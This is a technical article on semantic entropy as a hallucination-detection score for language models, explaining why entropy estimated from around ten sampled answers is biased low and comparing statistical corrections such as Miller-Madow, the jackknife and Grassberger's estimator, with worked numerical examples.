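# Correcting small-sample bias in sampling-based uncertainty estimates for language models

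## Measuring a model's uncertainty by asking it several times

Semantic entropy measures how widely a language model's answers to one question differ in meaning. A user asks the model the question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups. The entropy is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they differ more in meaning, and a high value suggests that the answer may be unreliable. The method needs no training data and works on questions that have no reference answer. However, users usually draw only five or ten answers per question, which makes the estimated entropy too low on average. In 2025 and 2026 researchers proposed several corrections, many of them adapted from older work on counting species and analysing signals from nerve cells. These corrections may not help users catch more wrong answers, even if they reduce the bias.

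### Why repeated answers carry information

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a random draw picks the next one. When the temperature setting is 1, the draw follows these probabilities, while near 0 it almost always picks the most likely token. Ten answers at temperature 1 are therefore ten independent draws from the model's distribution over possible answers. The more that distribution is concentrated on one answer, the more the ten will tend to agree.

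Most users also exclude unlikely tokens when sampling. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled at temperature 1 but restricted each draw to at most the 50 most likely tokens, and further to the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. Their answers therefore came from a slightly narrower distribution than the model's own.

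Counting different wordings as different answers would overstate how much the answers vary, because one answer can be worded in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced semantic entropy, gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and assigns probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The Shannon entropy of a distribution, measured in nats, is the sum of −p ln p over its outcomes. It is 0 when one outcome has all the probability and ln k when k outcomes are equally likely. The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94 nats. Merging the two ways of saying Paris leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats, which describes the model's uncertainty about the capital much better.

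### Grouping the answers and computing the entropy

The procedure draws n answers, groups those judged to have the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. Here n is the sampling budget, and each group is a meaning class.

Two answers belong in the same class only if each entails, or implies, the other. "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but the reverse is not true, so those answers belong in different classes. The entailment model receives the question with each answer, because a bare word such as "Paris" is not a claim on its own. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters trained to recognise entailment. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, to do the same. The program compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing class, adds it to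 a class if it finds a match, and otherwise starts a new one. Any entailment model makes some mistakes, and these cause errors in the grouping.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times what year a small-town library opened. Four answers give 1911, two give 1908, and 1899, 1913, 1920 and 1926 each appear once. The answers form six meaning classes, of sizes 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. This sample is the running example from here on.

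The simplest way to get an entropy from such a sample is to treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. Statisticians call this the plug-in estimate, and for meaning classes it goes by the name of discrete semantic entropy. With k observed classes of sizes n₁ to n_k, the formula is

$$\hat H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{n_i}{n}\,\ln\frac{n_i}{n}$$

For the running sample, the class of four contributes 0.37, the class of two 0.32, and the four classes of one 0.23 each. The total is exactly ln 5, or about 1.61 nats, the same score as if the model chose evenly among five answers. More than half of it (0.92) comes from the years that appeared only once. The formula gives no probability to years that did not appear, which causes the downward bias.

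Discrete semantic entropy needs nothing but the text of the answers. When the model's provider also reveals token probabilities, a second formula can use them. The probability of one exact wording s, its sequence probability p(s), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Adding up the sequence probabilities within each class C_i and rescaling so that the classes sum to one gives

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} p(s)}{\sum_{s} p(s)}, \qquad \hat H_w = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \tilde p_i \ln \tilde p_i$$

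where the sum in the denominator runs over all the sampled answers. A small case shows how far the two formulas can differ. Take three differently worded answers with sequence probabilities 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04, the first in one class and the other two in another. By counting, the classes have weights 1/3 and 2/3 and the entropy is 0.64. By probability they have weights 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.56. The three wordings together hold only 0.40 of the model's probability, and the rescaling spreads the missing 0.60 over the observed classes in proportion to their weights.

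Two details of the weighted version have changed over time or vary between users. Long answers have low sequence probabilities because those probabilities are products of more factors, so Farquhar and colleagues replaced p(s) with the geometric mean of the token probabilities. They note that this length normalisation has some empirical success but little theoretical justification. For the final step, the 2023 paper took the plain average of −ln p over the observed classes and described the result as unbiased. This is generally not true, because an unbiased average would have to weight each class by how often the model produces it. The 2024 paper replaced the plain average with the rescaled sum given above.

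### The errors the method targets, and how researchers test it

Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect one kind of error, which they call confabulation, meaning a fluent claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, in that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. Repeated sampling exposes this kind of error, but it does not detect a falsehood that the model learned from its training data and repeats every time, because ten identical wrong answers have zero entropy. Farquhar said so in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

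The standard test does not separate the two kinds. For each benchmark question, researchers draw one extra answer at a low temperature (0.1 in the 2024 paper), treat it as the model's best guess, and mark it right or wrong against a reference. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 for the marking, while Kuhn and colleagues had used a rule based on word overlap. The entropy comes from the other answers, sampled at the higher temperature. The test therefore measures whether scatter among ten answers predicts an error in an eleventh, whatever the cause of that error. For this reason, the 2024 paper calls its results a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, finds that most work in the field tests against correctness in this way, often without stating exactly what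 counts as correct.

Researchers usually compare uncertainty scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score that ranks every wrong answer above every right one gives 1.

In an example with five questions, the model gets three right, with entropies of 0, 0.33 and 0.69, and two wrong, with entropies of 0.50 and 1.61. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer at 1.61 has a higher entropy than all three right answers, and the one at 0.50 has a higher entropy than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUROC depends only on the order of the entropies, so adding 0.5 to all five, or doubling them, would not change it.

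### Why budgets stay near ten

Each extra answer requires another run of the model, so sampling k answers takes k times the computation of generating one (Lin, Lan and colleagues, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026). *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) gives the overhead of semantic entropy as five to ten times. Researchers have tried to avoid this by training probes, small classifiers that predict the semantic entropy from the model's internal state in a single run. However, probes need access to that internal state, which commercial providers often withhold.

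Grouping the answers adds more computation. In the worst case, every answer has to be compared with every other, which makes n(n−1)/2 pairs, and entailment has to be judged in both directions for each pair. Ten answers make 45 pairs and need 90 judgements, and twenty make 190 pairs and need 380. Comparing each answer only with the first member of each class usually reduces this number considerably. In the running sample, it takes between 20 and 38 comparisons, depending on the order in which the classes appear.

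How much computation the grouping adds depends on the judge. Kuhn and colleagues considered it small compared with generation, since their classifier was far smaller than the language model under study. That argument is weaker when the judge is a second large model. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, count the computation for both generation and grouping, and conclude that even ten generations per prompt require too much for many practical uses.

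Kuhn and colleagues also found an early empirical reason to stop at ten. They tried up to 20 answers per question with three model sizes on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a given passage, and found that using more than 10 did not significantly improve detection of wrong answers. Later papers mostly kept that number, and *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) calls n = 10 the "typical" sample size for that reason. However, the finding was about how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones. A sample can be large enough for that and still too small to estimate the entropy accurately.

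### The original results and the method's standing in 2026

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models from Meta, with up to 30 billion parameters. For the largest model, the AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA. Length-normalised entropy over wordings reached 0.80 and 0.75. They found that a temperature of 0.5 worked best, though 1 later became standard. They also tried counting the meaning classes instead of computing the entropy. Ten answers to a TriviaQA question fell into 3.89 classes on average when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. The count alone had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, but on CoQA it reached only 0.66, much worse than the entropy.

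The 2024 paper, published in *Nature*, made the method widely known. It covered six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, with topics including trivia, biomedicine and school mathematics. Averaged over these 30 combinations, with ten answers per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state. The discrete version performed about as well as the weighted one, so the method could also be used with models that provide only text.

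Farquhar and colleagues used the discrete version on GPT-4 to check 150 factual claims, 45 of them false, in biographies the model had written. For each claim, they generated six questions that it might answer and drew three new answers to each question. They computed each question's entropy from four answers, the three new ones and the original claim, and then averaged the six entropies.

By 2026, semantic entropy had become a standard point of comparison. Liang and colleagues describe it as the foundational work of its family and list eleven methods, including semantic entropy, that group answers into discrete classes of meaning. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it as one of six baselines. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source Python package from the American health company CVS Health that includes the discrete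 version. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate in clinical workflows.

Lin and colleagues point out that semantic entropy is hard to apply to AI agents, which act through software tools, because the wording of an action does not determine its effect. For example, two different database queries can return the same result, and an entailment model cannot detect this. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports that the method becomes less effective as newer models give longer one-sentence answers, because it ignores how close two classes are in meaning and how much the answers within a class vary.

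Semantic entropy has also performed less well in recent comparisons than in the original ones. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors under one protocol, with five answers per question at temperature 1. On question answering, semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.66 across four models from the Llama and Qwen families. Perplexity, which is computed from the token probabilities of a single answer, scored higher on all four, from 0.67 to 0.76. The benchmark used different models from the 2024 study and marked answers differently, and some of its question sets are multiple-choice or come with a passage to read. It also used half as many samples, and the results do not show how much of the drop comes from that.

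## Why entropy from a few samples comes out too low

Suppose a model gives answers with two possible meanings, each equally likely, so that its true entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and a user draws only two answers. Half the time the answers differ in meaning, and the plug-in estimate is 0.693, which is correct. The other half of the time they agree, and the estimate is 0. No pair can give an estimate above 0.693, so no overestimates offset the zeros, and the average over many pairs is 0.347, half the true value.

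The plug-in estimate is too low on average, however many answers are sampled, as long as the model can give answers with different meanings. The size of the error varies a great deal, depending mostly on the number of possible meanings relative to the number of sampled answers.

### The average cannot exceed the true value

Let p_i be the true probability of meaning class i, and let p̂_i = n_i/n be the fraction of the n sampled answers that fall in it. The bias of an estimate is its average over repeated samples of n answers minus the true value. Each p̂_i has no bias, because its average is p_i.

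The bias comes from the shape of the entropy formula. Each class contributes −p ln p, and the function −x ln x is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph runs below the curve. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function's values is never more than its value at the average. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, apply this to each class and add up the results. With E standing for the average over repeated samples,

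$$\mathbb{E}[\hat H] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[-\hat p_i \ln \hat p_i] \;\le\; \sum_i -p_i \ln p_i = H$$

In the two-answer case, the fraction for either meaning is 0, ½ or 1, and it averages ½. But −x ln x is 0 at both 0 and 1 and 0.347 at ½, so each meaning's average contribution to the entropy is only half the correct value of 0.347. The average estimate equals the true entropy only when the model has a single possible meaning.

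### How large the gap is

Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the error but not its size. The size follows from an identity in Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, a paper written partly for neuroscientists who measure the information in nerve signals. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D(\hat p\,\|\,p) = \sum_i \hat p_i \ln \frac{\hat p_i}{p_i}$$

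The divergence is 0 when the observed fractions match the true probabilities exactly and positive otherwise. A little algebra splits the plug-in estimate into two terms:

$$\hat H = -\sum_i \hat p_i \ln p_i \;-\; D(\hat p\,\|\,p)$$

The sum on the left is linear in the fractions, so averaging replaces each p̂_i with p_i and gives the true entropy H. What remains is the bias:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat H] - H = -\,\mathbb{E}[D(\hat p\,\|\,p)]$$

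The shortfall therefore equals the average divergence of the observed frequencies from the true ones. In the two-answer case, two samples that agree give a divergence of ln 2 and two that differ give 0, which averages to the 0.347 found above.

When the fractions are close to the true probabilities, a second-order Taylor expansion turns the divergence into a sum of squared errors, (p̂_i − p_i)²/(2p_i). The average squared error of a fraction is p_i(1 − p_i)/n. Dividing by 2p_i leaves (1 − p_i)/(2n) for each class, and adding these up over K classes gives

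$$\mathbb{E}[\hat H] - H \approx -\frac{K-1}{2n}$$

Miller published this result in 1955. The probabilities cancel, so the formula depends only on the number of answers and the number of classes, K. But K is the semantic alphabet size, which counts unseen meanings as well as seen ones, and nobody knows it for a real question. Later terms of the expansion contain the unknown probabilities, which is why, according to *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023), the usual correction stops at the first order.

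### When the formula fails

Mesner (2025), in *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator*, writes out the full series for the bias. The terms after the second order divide by increasing powers of p_i, the probability of meaning i, so no bound on them stays small when a meaning is rare. The expansion also assumes that the observed fraction of answers with each meaning is close to that meaning's probability. With ten answers, the fraction can only be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, so it is never close to 0.01 for a meaning with that probability.

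The corrected estimate can be far too high. A meaning with probability 0.0001 contributes less than 0.001 nats to the true entropy, but the formula adds 1/(2n) for it, which is 0.05 nats at n = 10. A thousand such meanings would add 50 nats, although together they contribute less than one nat to the true entropy.

Paninski proves that the formula becomes exact in the limit where the expected count np_i of even the rarest class grows large. Ten samples are far too few for this unless the model's answers have very few possible meanings, because even an expected count of five per class allows only two classes. Paninski also shows that the shortfall is never more than ln(1 + (K − 1)/n), whatever the distribution or sample size.

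### Ten meanings, ten answers

An exact calculation is possible when the true distribution is known. The number of times a class appears in n answers follows a binomial distribution, so Paninski averages over all possible counts j:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat H] = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(-\frac{j}{n}\ln\frac{j}{n}\right)\binom{n}{j}p_i^{\,j}(1-p_i)^{n-j}$$

If a model's answers have ten equally likely meanings, the true entropy is ln 10, or 2.303 nats. For ten sampled answers, the formula gives an average plug-in value of 1.769 nats, which is 0.533 too low. The first-order approximation predicts a shortfall of 9/20, or 0.45, which is about a sixth smaller than the actual shortfall.

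The estimated entropy is too low because some meanings repeat while others never appear. On average, 3.5 of the ten meanings never appear, 3.9 appear once, 1.9 appear twice and 0.7 appear three times or more. A meaning that never appears contributes nothing, and one that appears once contributes the correct 0.230 nats because its observed fraction, 0.1, equals its true probability. A meaning that appears twice contributes 0.322 nats, less than the 0.460 that two meanings appearing once each would contribute.

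The estimate is too low here because some meanings are missing from the sample and because those that do appear have uneven counts, although their true probabilities are equal. If a sample contains k of the ten meanings, the entropy of the true distribution restricted to those k is ln k. This averages 1.862 over all samples, so the missing meanings account for 0.441 of the shortfall. The uneven counts account for the other 0.092.

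Unseen meanings account for less of the shortfall when there are few possible meanings. With two equally likely meanings and ten answers, both appear in 511 out of 512 samples, and nearly all of the shortfall, which is only 0.053, comes from uneven counts. Mesner notes that unobserved classes dominate the bias when the number of classes is large or unknown. Their contribution is also harder to correct, because the sample contains no examples of them.

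The ten answers to the earlier library question, with class sizes of 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, could have come from a model like this one. When ten years are equally likely, about 5% of ten-answer samples have exactly those class sizes. The plug-in estimate of 1.61 nats would then be 0.69 nats below the true entropy. The same answers could also have come from a model that is much more likely to answer 1911 than any other year and has a much lower entropy. The sample alone is not enough to tell which.

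### The bias grows with the number of meanings

Repeating the exact calculation for other numbers of equally likely meanings, always with ten answers, gives the following values in nats.

| Possible meanings | Meanings seen, on average | True entropy | Average plug-in estimate | Shortfall | First-order formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.693 | 0.640 | 0.053 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.609 | 1.375 | 0.234 | 0.20 |
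| 10 | 6.5 | 2.303 | 1.769 | 0.533 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 2.996 | 2.015 | 0.981 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 9.1 | 3.912 | 2.182 | 1.730 | 2.45 |

The shortfall rises from 8% of the true entropy at two meanings to 44% at fifty. The estimate is therefore least accurate for the questions on which the model is most uncertain, the ones a user most wants to find. The first-order formula slightly underestimates the shortfall when there are few meanings and greatly overestimates it at fifty. It is nearly right at twenty only by coincidence, since each meaning's expected count there is just 0.5. Paninski's bound is much closer at fifty, where it limits the shortfall to 1.775.

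The number of sampled answers also limits how high the plug-in estimate can go. Ten answers can form at most ten classes, so the estimate cannot exceed ln 10, whatever the model's true entropy. With five answers, the limit is ln 5, or about 1.609.

*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) defines a question as under-sampled when the model's possible answers have more distinct meanings than the number of answers drawn, so some meanings must go unseen. But meanings often go unseen well before that point. With ten possible meanings and ten answers, a question falls just outside the definition, yet more than a third of the meanings still go unseen on average.

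A sample misses meanings even more often when some are rarer than others. McCabe and colleagues considered a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the most common, the third is one-third as likely, and so on. They calculated that ten answers miss at least one meaning on average when there are more than four.

However, missing a rare meaning lowers the entropy estimate less than missing a common one. McCabe and Huang simulated samples of ten from several families of distributions, with 1,000 trials for each, and measured the root-mean-squared error (the square root of the average squared error). For equally likely classes, the plug-in error averaged 0.33 with 2 to 10 classes and 1.39 with 20 to 50. For a steep Zipf distribution, where a few classes hold most of the probability, the averages for the same ranges were 0.37 and 0.81. The bias therefore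 depends on more than the number of meanings, and when a model has one dominant answer and a long tail of rare ones, the plug-in estimate falls short by less than the table suggests.

Paninski proves that for any fixed distribution with more than one outcome, the bias shrinks with every added sample. But Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions*, prove that the plug-in estimate is reliable for every distribution with a given number of classes if and only if the number of samples is large compared with the number of classes.

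### Bias is not the same as scatter

An estimate can also be wrong because it varies from sample to sample. The variance measures this scatter around the estimate's own average, and the mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias.

For ten meanings and ten answers, the standard deviation of the plug-in estimate is 0.18 nats, about a third of the shortfall, so bias accounts for roughly 90% of the mean squared error. Paninski shows the same pattern with 500 equally likely outcomes and samples of 10, 100, 500 and 1,000. At every sample size the estimates cluster tightly, and they approach the true value only slowly as the sample grows.

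The error is easy to overlook. A user who computes the entropy of ten answers and then repeats the process with ten new ones will often get a similar number, and may take the agreement as a sign of accuracy even though both estimates may be too low. Paninski warns that standard confidence intervals drastically underestimate the error because they reflect the scatter of the estimates and not their bias. Reducing the bias can also increase the variance. In McCabe and Huang's simulations, the estimators with the lowest bias in under-sampled cases tended to have the highest variance.

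### A low average does not mean a low value every time

The plug-in estimate is too low on average, but it can be too high on a particular question. This happens most easily when the true entropy is close to zero.

Suppose a model gives one answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its true entropy is 0.056 nats. In 90% of samples of ten answers, all the answers agree and the estimate is 0. In about 9%, the rare answer appears once and the estimate is 0.325, nearly six times the true value. The average estimate is 0.032, so the estimate is biased downward, but a user who draws the rare answer will think the model is much less certain than it is.

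McCabe and colleagues found three real cases of this kind with Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, on questions that have several acceptable answers. For each question, 100 answers contained only two meanings, both of which appeared in the first ten. The entropy computed from all 100 answers was below 0.05. An estimate corrected for unseen meanings was about ten times as high, because the correction treated the early appearance of a rare meaning as evidence of many more unseen meanings. Token probabilities can reduce this problem by giving the rare answer an appropriately small weight.

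The derivation above assumes that every answer is in the right class, but grouping errors can also raise the estimate. McCabe and colleagues point out that if an entailment model often fails to recognise equivalent wordings, it will create extra classes, and the final estimate may then be too high even though the formula is biased low.

### What overconfidence means here

Entropy estimated from a few samples tends to be too low, which makes the model look more certain than it is. This bias differs from what researchers often call overconfidence, where a model states a high probability of being right but is right less often than that. The model's distribution over answers stays the same however many answers a user draws.

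Users may take the estimate at face value. The average estimate for the ten-meaning model is 1.769 nats, which is the entropy of an even choice among about six meanings, since e^1.769 is 5.9. A user would therefore conclude that the model has about six possible meanings when it has ten. With fifty equally likely meanings, the average estimate corresponds to fewer than nine.

The other problem arises when users compare the estimate with a threshold set with a larger sample. For the ten-meaning model, the average estimate is 1.35 with five answers, 1.77 with ten and 2.26 with a hundred. Suppose a developer studies a system with a hundred answers per question and decides to withhold an answer whenever the estimated entropy is above 2.0. The rule then withholds the ten-meaning model's answer almost every time. If the developer later cuts the sample to ten answers to save money but keeps the threshold,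 the estimate exceeds 2.0 in only 13% of samples. The system now lets through most of the answers the rule was meant to stop, although the model is as uncertain as before. A threshold tuned on ten-answer estimates would already allow for much of the shortfall.

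## Corrections from neural coding and physics

To measure how much information a nerve cell's spikes (brief electrical pulses) carry about a stimulus, neuroscientists have to estimate entropies, usually from few samples. They present the same stimulus to an animal many times and record a slightly different sequence of spikes each time, but the length of the recording limits the number of repetitions. The entropy of the responses to one repeated stimulus is called the noise entropy. Semantic entropy is closely analogous, with a repeated question in place of the stimulus.

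A neuron can have a very large number of possible responses. *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains* studied a motion-sensitive cell in the fly's visual system. It divided time into 3-millisecond steps and treated the pattern of spikes in a longer window as a "word". At 40 spikes per second, a 100-millisecond window allows roughly 200,000 words with significant probability. Seeing each word even once would take more than three hours of recording, which experimenters rarely have.

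### Low entropies make information look high

The information that responses carry about stimuli is the entropy of all responses minus the noise entropy, which is the average entropy of the responses to a single stimulus. Both estimates are too low in small samples, but the noise entropy is more biased because each stimulus has only a few trials, so the difference usually overestimates the information. *Photoreceptive retinal ganglion cells control the information rate of the optic nerve* gives this as the reason for correcting its estimates.

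Suppose a cell has ten equally likely responses that do not depend on the stimulus, and an experimenter presents ten stimuli ten times each. The ten responses to one stimulus have an average plug-in entropy of 1.77 nats, as in the ten-meaning example, while all hundred responses together give 2.26 nats. The estimated information is the difference, 0.49 nats, although the true information is zero. *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures* (Panzeri and Treves, 1996) describes the same effect and notes that the error can be as large as the quantity being measured.

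The problem also appears in newer work. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* simulated cells that respond to an animal's location and found that the uncorrected calculation overestimated the cells' information content, though by less in larger samples.

### Adding the expected shortfall back

The oldest correction uses the first-order formula for the bias, (K − 1)/(2n). Since K is unknown, the Miller-Madow estimate replaces it with k, the number of classes in the sample:

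$$\hat H_{MM} = \hat H + \frac{k-1}{2n}$$

The running sample has six classes among ten answers, so the correction adds 5/20, or 0.25, and raises the estimate from 1.61 to 1.86 nats. For a model with ten equally likely meanings, ten answers contain 6.5 classes on average. The correction then adds 0.28 and brings the average estimate to 2.05, which is still 0.26 below the true value of 2.30.

Miller-Madow removes only about half of the shortfall here, partly because it doesn't count unseen classes. It works well when there are few classes and the sample contains them all, which is also when the plug-in estimate needs the least correction. With ten answers, it adds at most 0.45 nats. Paninski shows that when there are far fewer samples than classes, it removes only half a nat of bias, however large the bias is.

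Panzeri and Treves tried to count the missing classes as well. For spike data, the first-order error in the information, in nats, is

$$\frac{1}{2N}\left[\sum_s R_s - R - (S-1)\right]$$

where N is the total number of trials, S the number of stimuli, R_s the number of responses that stimulus s can produce, and R the number that can occur at all. Counting only the responses observed for each stimulus makes the correction too small. Counting every response the experiment allows makes it too large, because some stimuli never produce some responses.

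They solved this by trying different values of R_s. For each one, they estimated the probabilities of the responses, using a simple assumption about those not yet seen, and calculated how many different responses the trials should contain. They kept the value that brought this number closest to the number observed. In a simulation with 16 stimuli and 16 response categories, this method gave good estimates from about 16 trials per stimulus, while the uncorrected calculation needed 256 for similar precision.

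A simplified version assumes that all classes are equally likely. Ten answers would then contain 5.9 distinct classes on average if there were eight possible classes, and 6.2 if there were nine. The running sample contains six, which is closer to 5.9, so the correction uses eight classes and becomes 7/20, giving an estimate of 1.96. However, four of the ten answers gave the same year, which makes equal probabilities doubtful, and uneven probabilities would allow many more unseen classes.

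In the full method, the experimenter also chooses the response categories and knows how many there are, which limits the search for R_s. Semantic entropy lacks this advantage because nobody has a list of the meanings a model could give. Even with known categories, the correction fails if there are fewer trials than categories, and Panzeri and Treves found that adding higher-order terms then makes the correction worse.

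*Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures* (Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues, 2007) recommends combining a general bias correction with a shuffling procedure. Shuffling mixes parts of a response, such as its successive time steps, between repeats of the same stimulus. The combination is unbiased when the number of trials per stimulus is at least about the number of possible responses. It cannot be applied to semantic entropy, because a meaning class has no parts to shuffle.

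### Extrapolating to an infinite sample

If the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, there is no need to know K. One can compute the entropy from parts of the data, see how it rises as the parts grow, and continue the curve to an infinite sample. Strong and colleagues fitted

$$\hat H(n) = H_0 + \frac{a}{n} + \frac{b}{n^2}$$

to parts of their recording and took H₀ as the true entropy. For windows of 30 milliseconds, the corrections were below one part in a thousand. At about 100 milliseconds, the second correction became significant and the extrapolation was no longer reliable. From the windows they could trust, they estimated that the cell transmitted 78 bits of information per second, about half of the total entropy of its spikes.

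The simplest version uses two sample sizes. If the error is exactly a/n, it is twice as large with five answers as with ten, so subtracting the five-answer estimate from twice the ten-answer estimate cancels the error. In the running sample, the plug-in estimate is 1.61 nats with all ten answers and averages 1.23 nats over all ways of choosing five of them. The extrapolated value is 2 × 1.61 − 1.23, or 1.99 nats.

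The jackknife applies the same idea to samples of n and n − 1. It leaves out each answer in turn, computes the entropy of the rest, and combines the results:

$$\hat H_{JK} = n\hat H - \frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat H_{-j}$$

Here Ĥ₋ⱼ is the plug-in estimate computed without answer j. In the running sample, these nine-answer estimates average 1.558, so the jackknife gives 10 × 1.609 − 9 × 1.558, or 2.07 nats.

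For ten equally likely meanings, the jackknife averages 2.26, only 0.04 too low. But it multiplies two similar numbers by ten and nine and then subtracts one product from the other, which magnifies chance differences between samples and raises the standard deviation from 0.18 for the plug-in estimate to 0.29. The jackknife is still worthwhile here because it lowers the root-mean-squared error from 0.56 to 0.30.

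Both methods fail when nearly every answer is different. The plug-in estimate then grows like ln n, which has no upper limit, so fitting a curve that levels off gives a meaningless endpoint. Here the jackknife recovers about one nat of the missing entropy, twice as much as Miller-Madow, according to Paninski. *Entropy and information in neural spike trains* (Nemenman, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck) points out that all corrections based on 1/n work only when the sampling error is already small. For harder cases, it uses a Bayesian method, the Nemenman-Shafee-Bialek estimator.

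### Replacing the logarithm

The plug-in estimate can also be written as ln n − (1/n) Σ nᵢ ln nᵢ. The physicist Peter Grassberger, in *Entropy Estimates from Insufficient Samplings*, looked for a function of the count to use in place of the logarithm, so that the average of each term would be closer to its true value. One good choice is the digamma function ψ, which for a whole number m is

$$\psi(m) = -\gamma + 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac{1}{m-1}$$

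where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The estimate is then

$$\hat H_\psi = \psi(n) - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{k} n_i\,\psi(n_i)$$

Euler's constant cancels, so the calculation needs only fractions. For the running sample, ψ(10) contributes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9, or 2.829. The class of four contributes 4 × 1.833, the class of two contributes 2 × 1, and the singletons contribute nothing. Dividing the total for the classes by ten gives 0.933, and subtracting this from 2.829 gives an estimate of 1.90 nats.

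Miller-Madow approximates this formula, because ψ(m) is close to ln m − 1/(2m) when m is large. The digamma version has a much smaller bias for well-sampled classes. Its remaining error shrinks roughly as e^(−z), where z is the expected count of a class.

Grassberger then found a sequence with a still smaller bias. It replaces ψ(m) with G_m, where

$$G_1 = -\gamma-\ln 2,\quad G_2 = G_1+2,\quad G_{2m+1}=G_{2m},\quad G_{2m+2}=G_{2m}+\frac{2}{2m+1}$$

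The running sample now gives 2.11 nats, and the average estimate for ten equally likely meanings is 2.31, very close to the true value of 2.30. *Entropy estimates of small data sets* (2008) calls this estimator the state of the art for Shannon entropy. Grassberger's analysis shows that its bias grows when the expected count per class is well below one, as with fifty meanings and ten answers.

An estimate that is accurate on average can also be far off on individual questions. For the earlier model that gives one answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, the refined estimate averages 0.053, close to the true 0.056. But when the rare answer appears once in a sample of ten, the correction raises the estimate from an already too high 0.325 to 0.56.

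### What the corrections do with ten answers

The next table compares these estimates in nats. The middle columns give exact averages over all samples of ten when the meanings are equally likely, and the last column gives the estimate when all ten answers differ. The extrapolated estimate uses samples of five and ten.

| Estimate | Running sample | Ten meanings (true value 2.30) | Fifty meanings (true value 3.91) | All ten answers differ |
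|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 1.61 | 1.77 | 2.18 | 2.30 |
| Miller-Madow | 1.86 | 2.05 | 2.59 | 2.75 |
| Digamma | 1.90 | 2.08 | 2.66 | 2.83 |
| Extrapolation | 1.99 | 2.19 | 2.81 | 3.00 |
| Jackknife | 2.07 | 2.26 | 3.01 | 3.25 |
| Refined digamma | 2.11 | 2.31 | 3.24 | 3.57 |

All the corrections reduce the bias, but none comes close to the true entropy at fifty meanings, because each formula gives a fixed estimate when all ten answers differ in meaning, the most variety a sample of ten can show. The last column lists these estimates. The highest is 3.57, the entropy of about 36 equally likely meanings, and a model with a thousand meanings would get the same score.

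### Shrinking toward an even distribution

The estimate can go higher if the user supplies the number of classes. Hausser and Strimmer (2008), in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, correct the probabilities first and then compute the entropy from them. They mix each observed fraction p̂_i with the value it would have if all K classes were equally likely:

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{\lambda}{K} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat p_i, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\sum_i \hat p_i^{\,2}}{(n-1)\sum_i\left(\frac1K-\hat p_i\right)^2}$$

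The sums run over all K classes, including those with a count of zero, and λ cannot exceed 1. The numerator reflects how much the observed frequencies vary by chance, and the denominator measures how far they are from even. When chance alone could explain the unevenness, λ is close to 1 and the estimate treats the classes as nearly equally likely. The procedure is equivalent to adding imaginary answers to every class, with the number calculated from the data.

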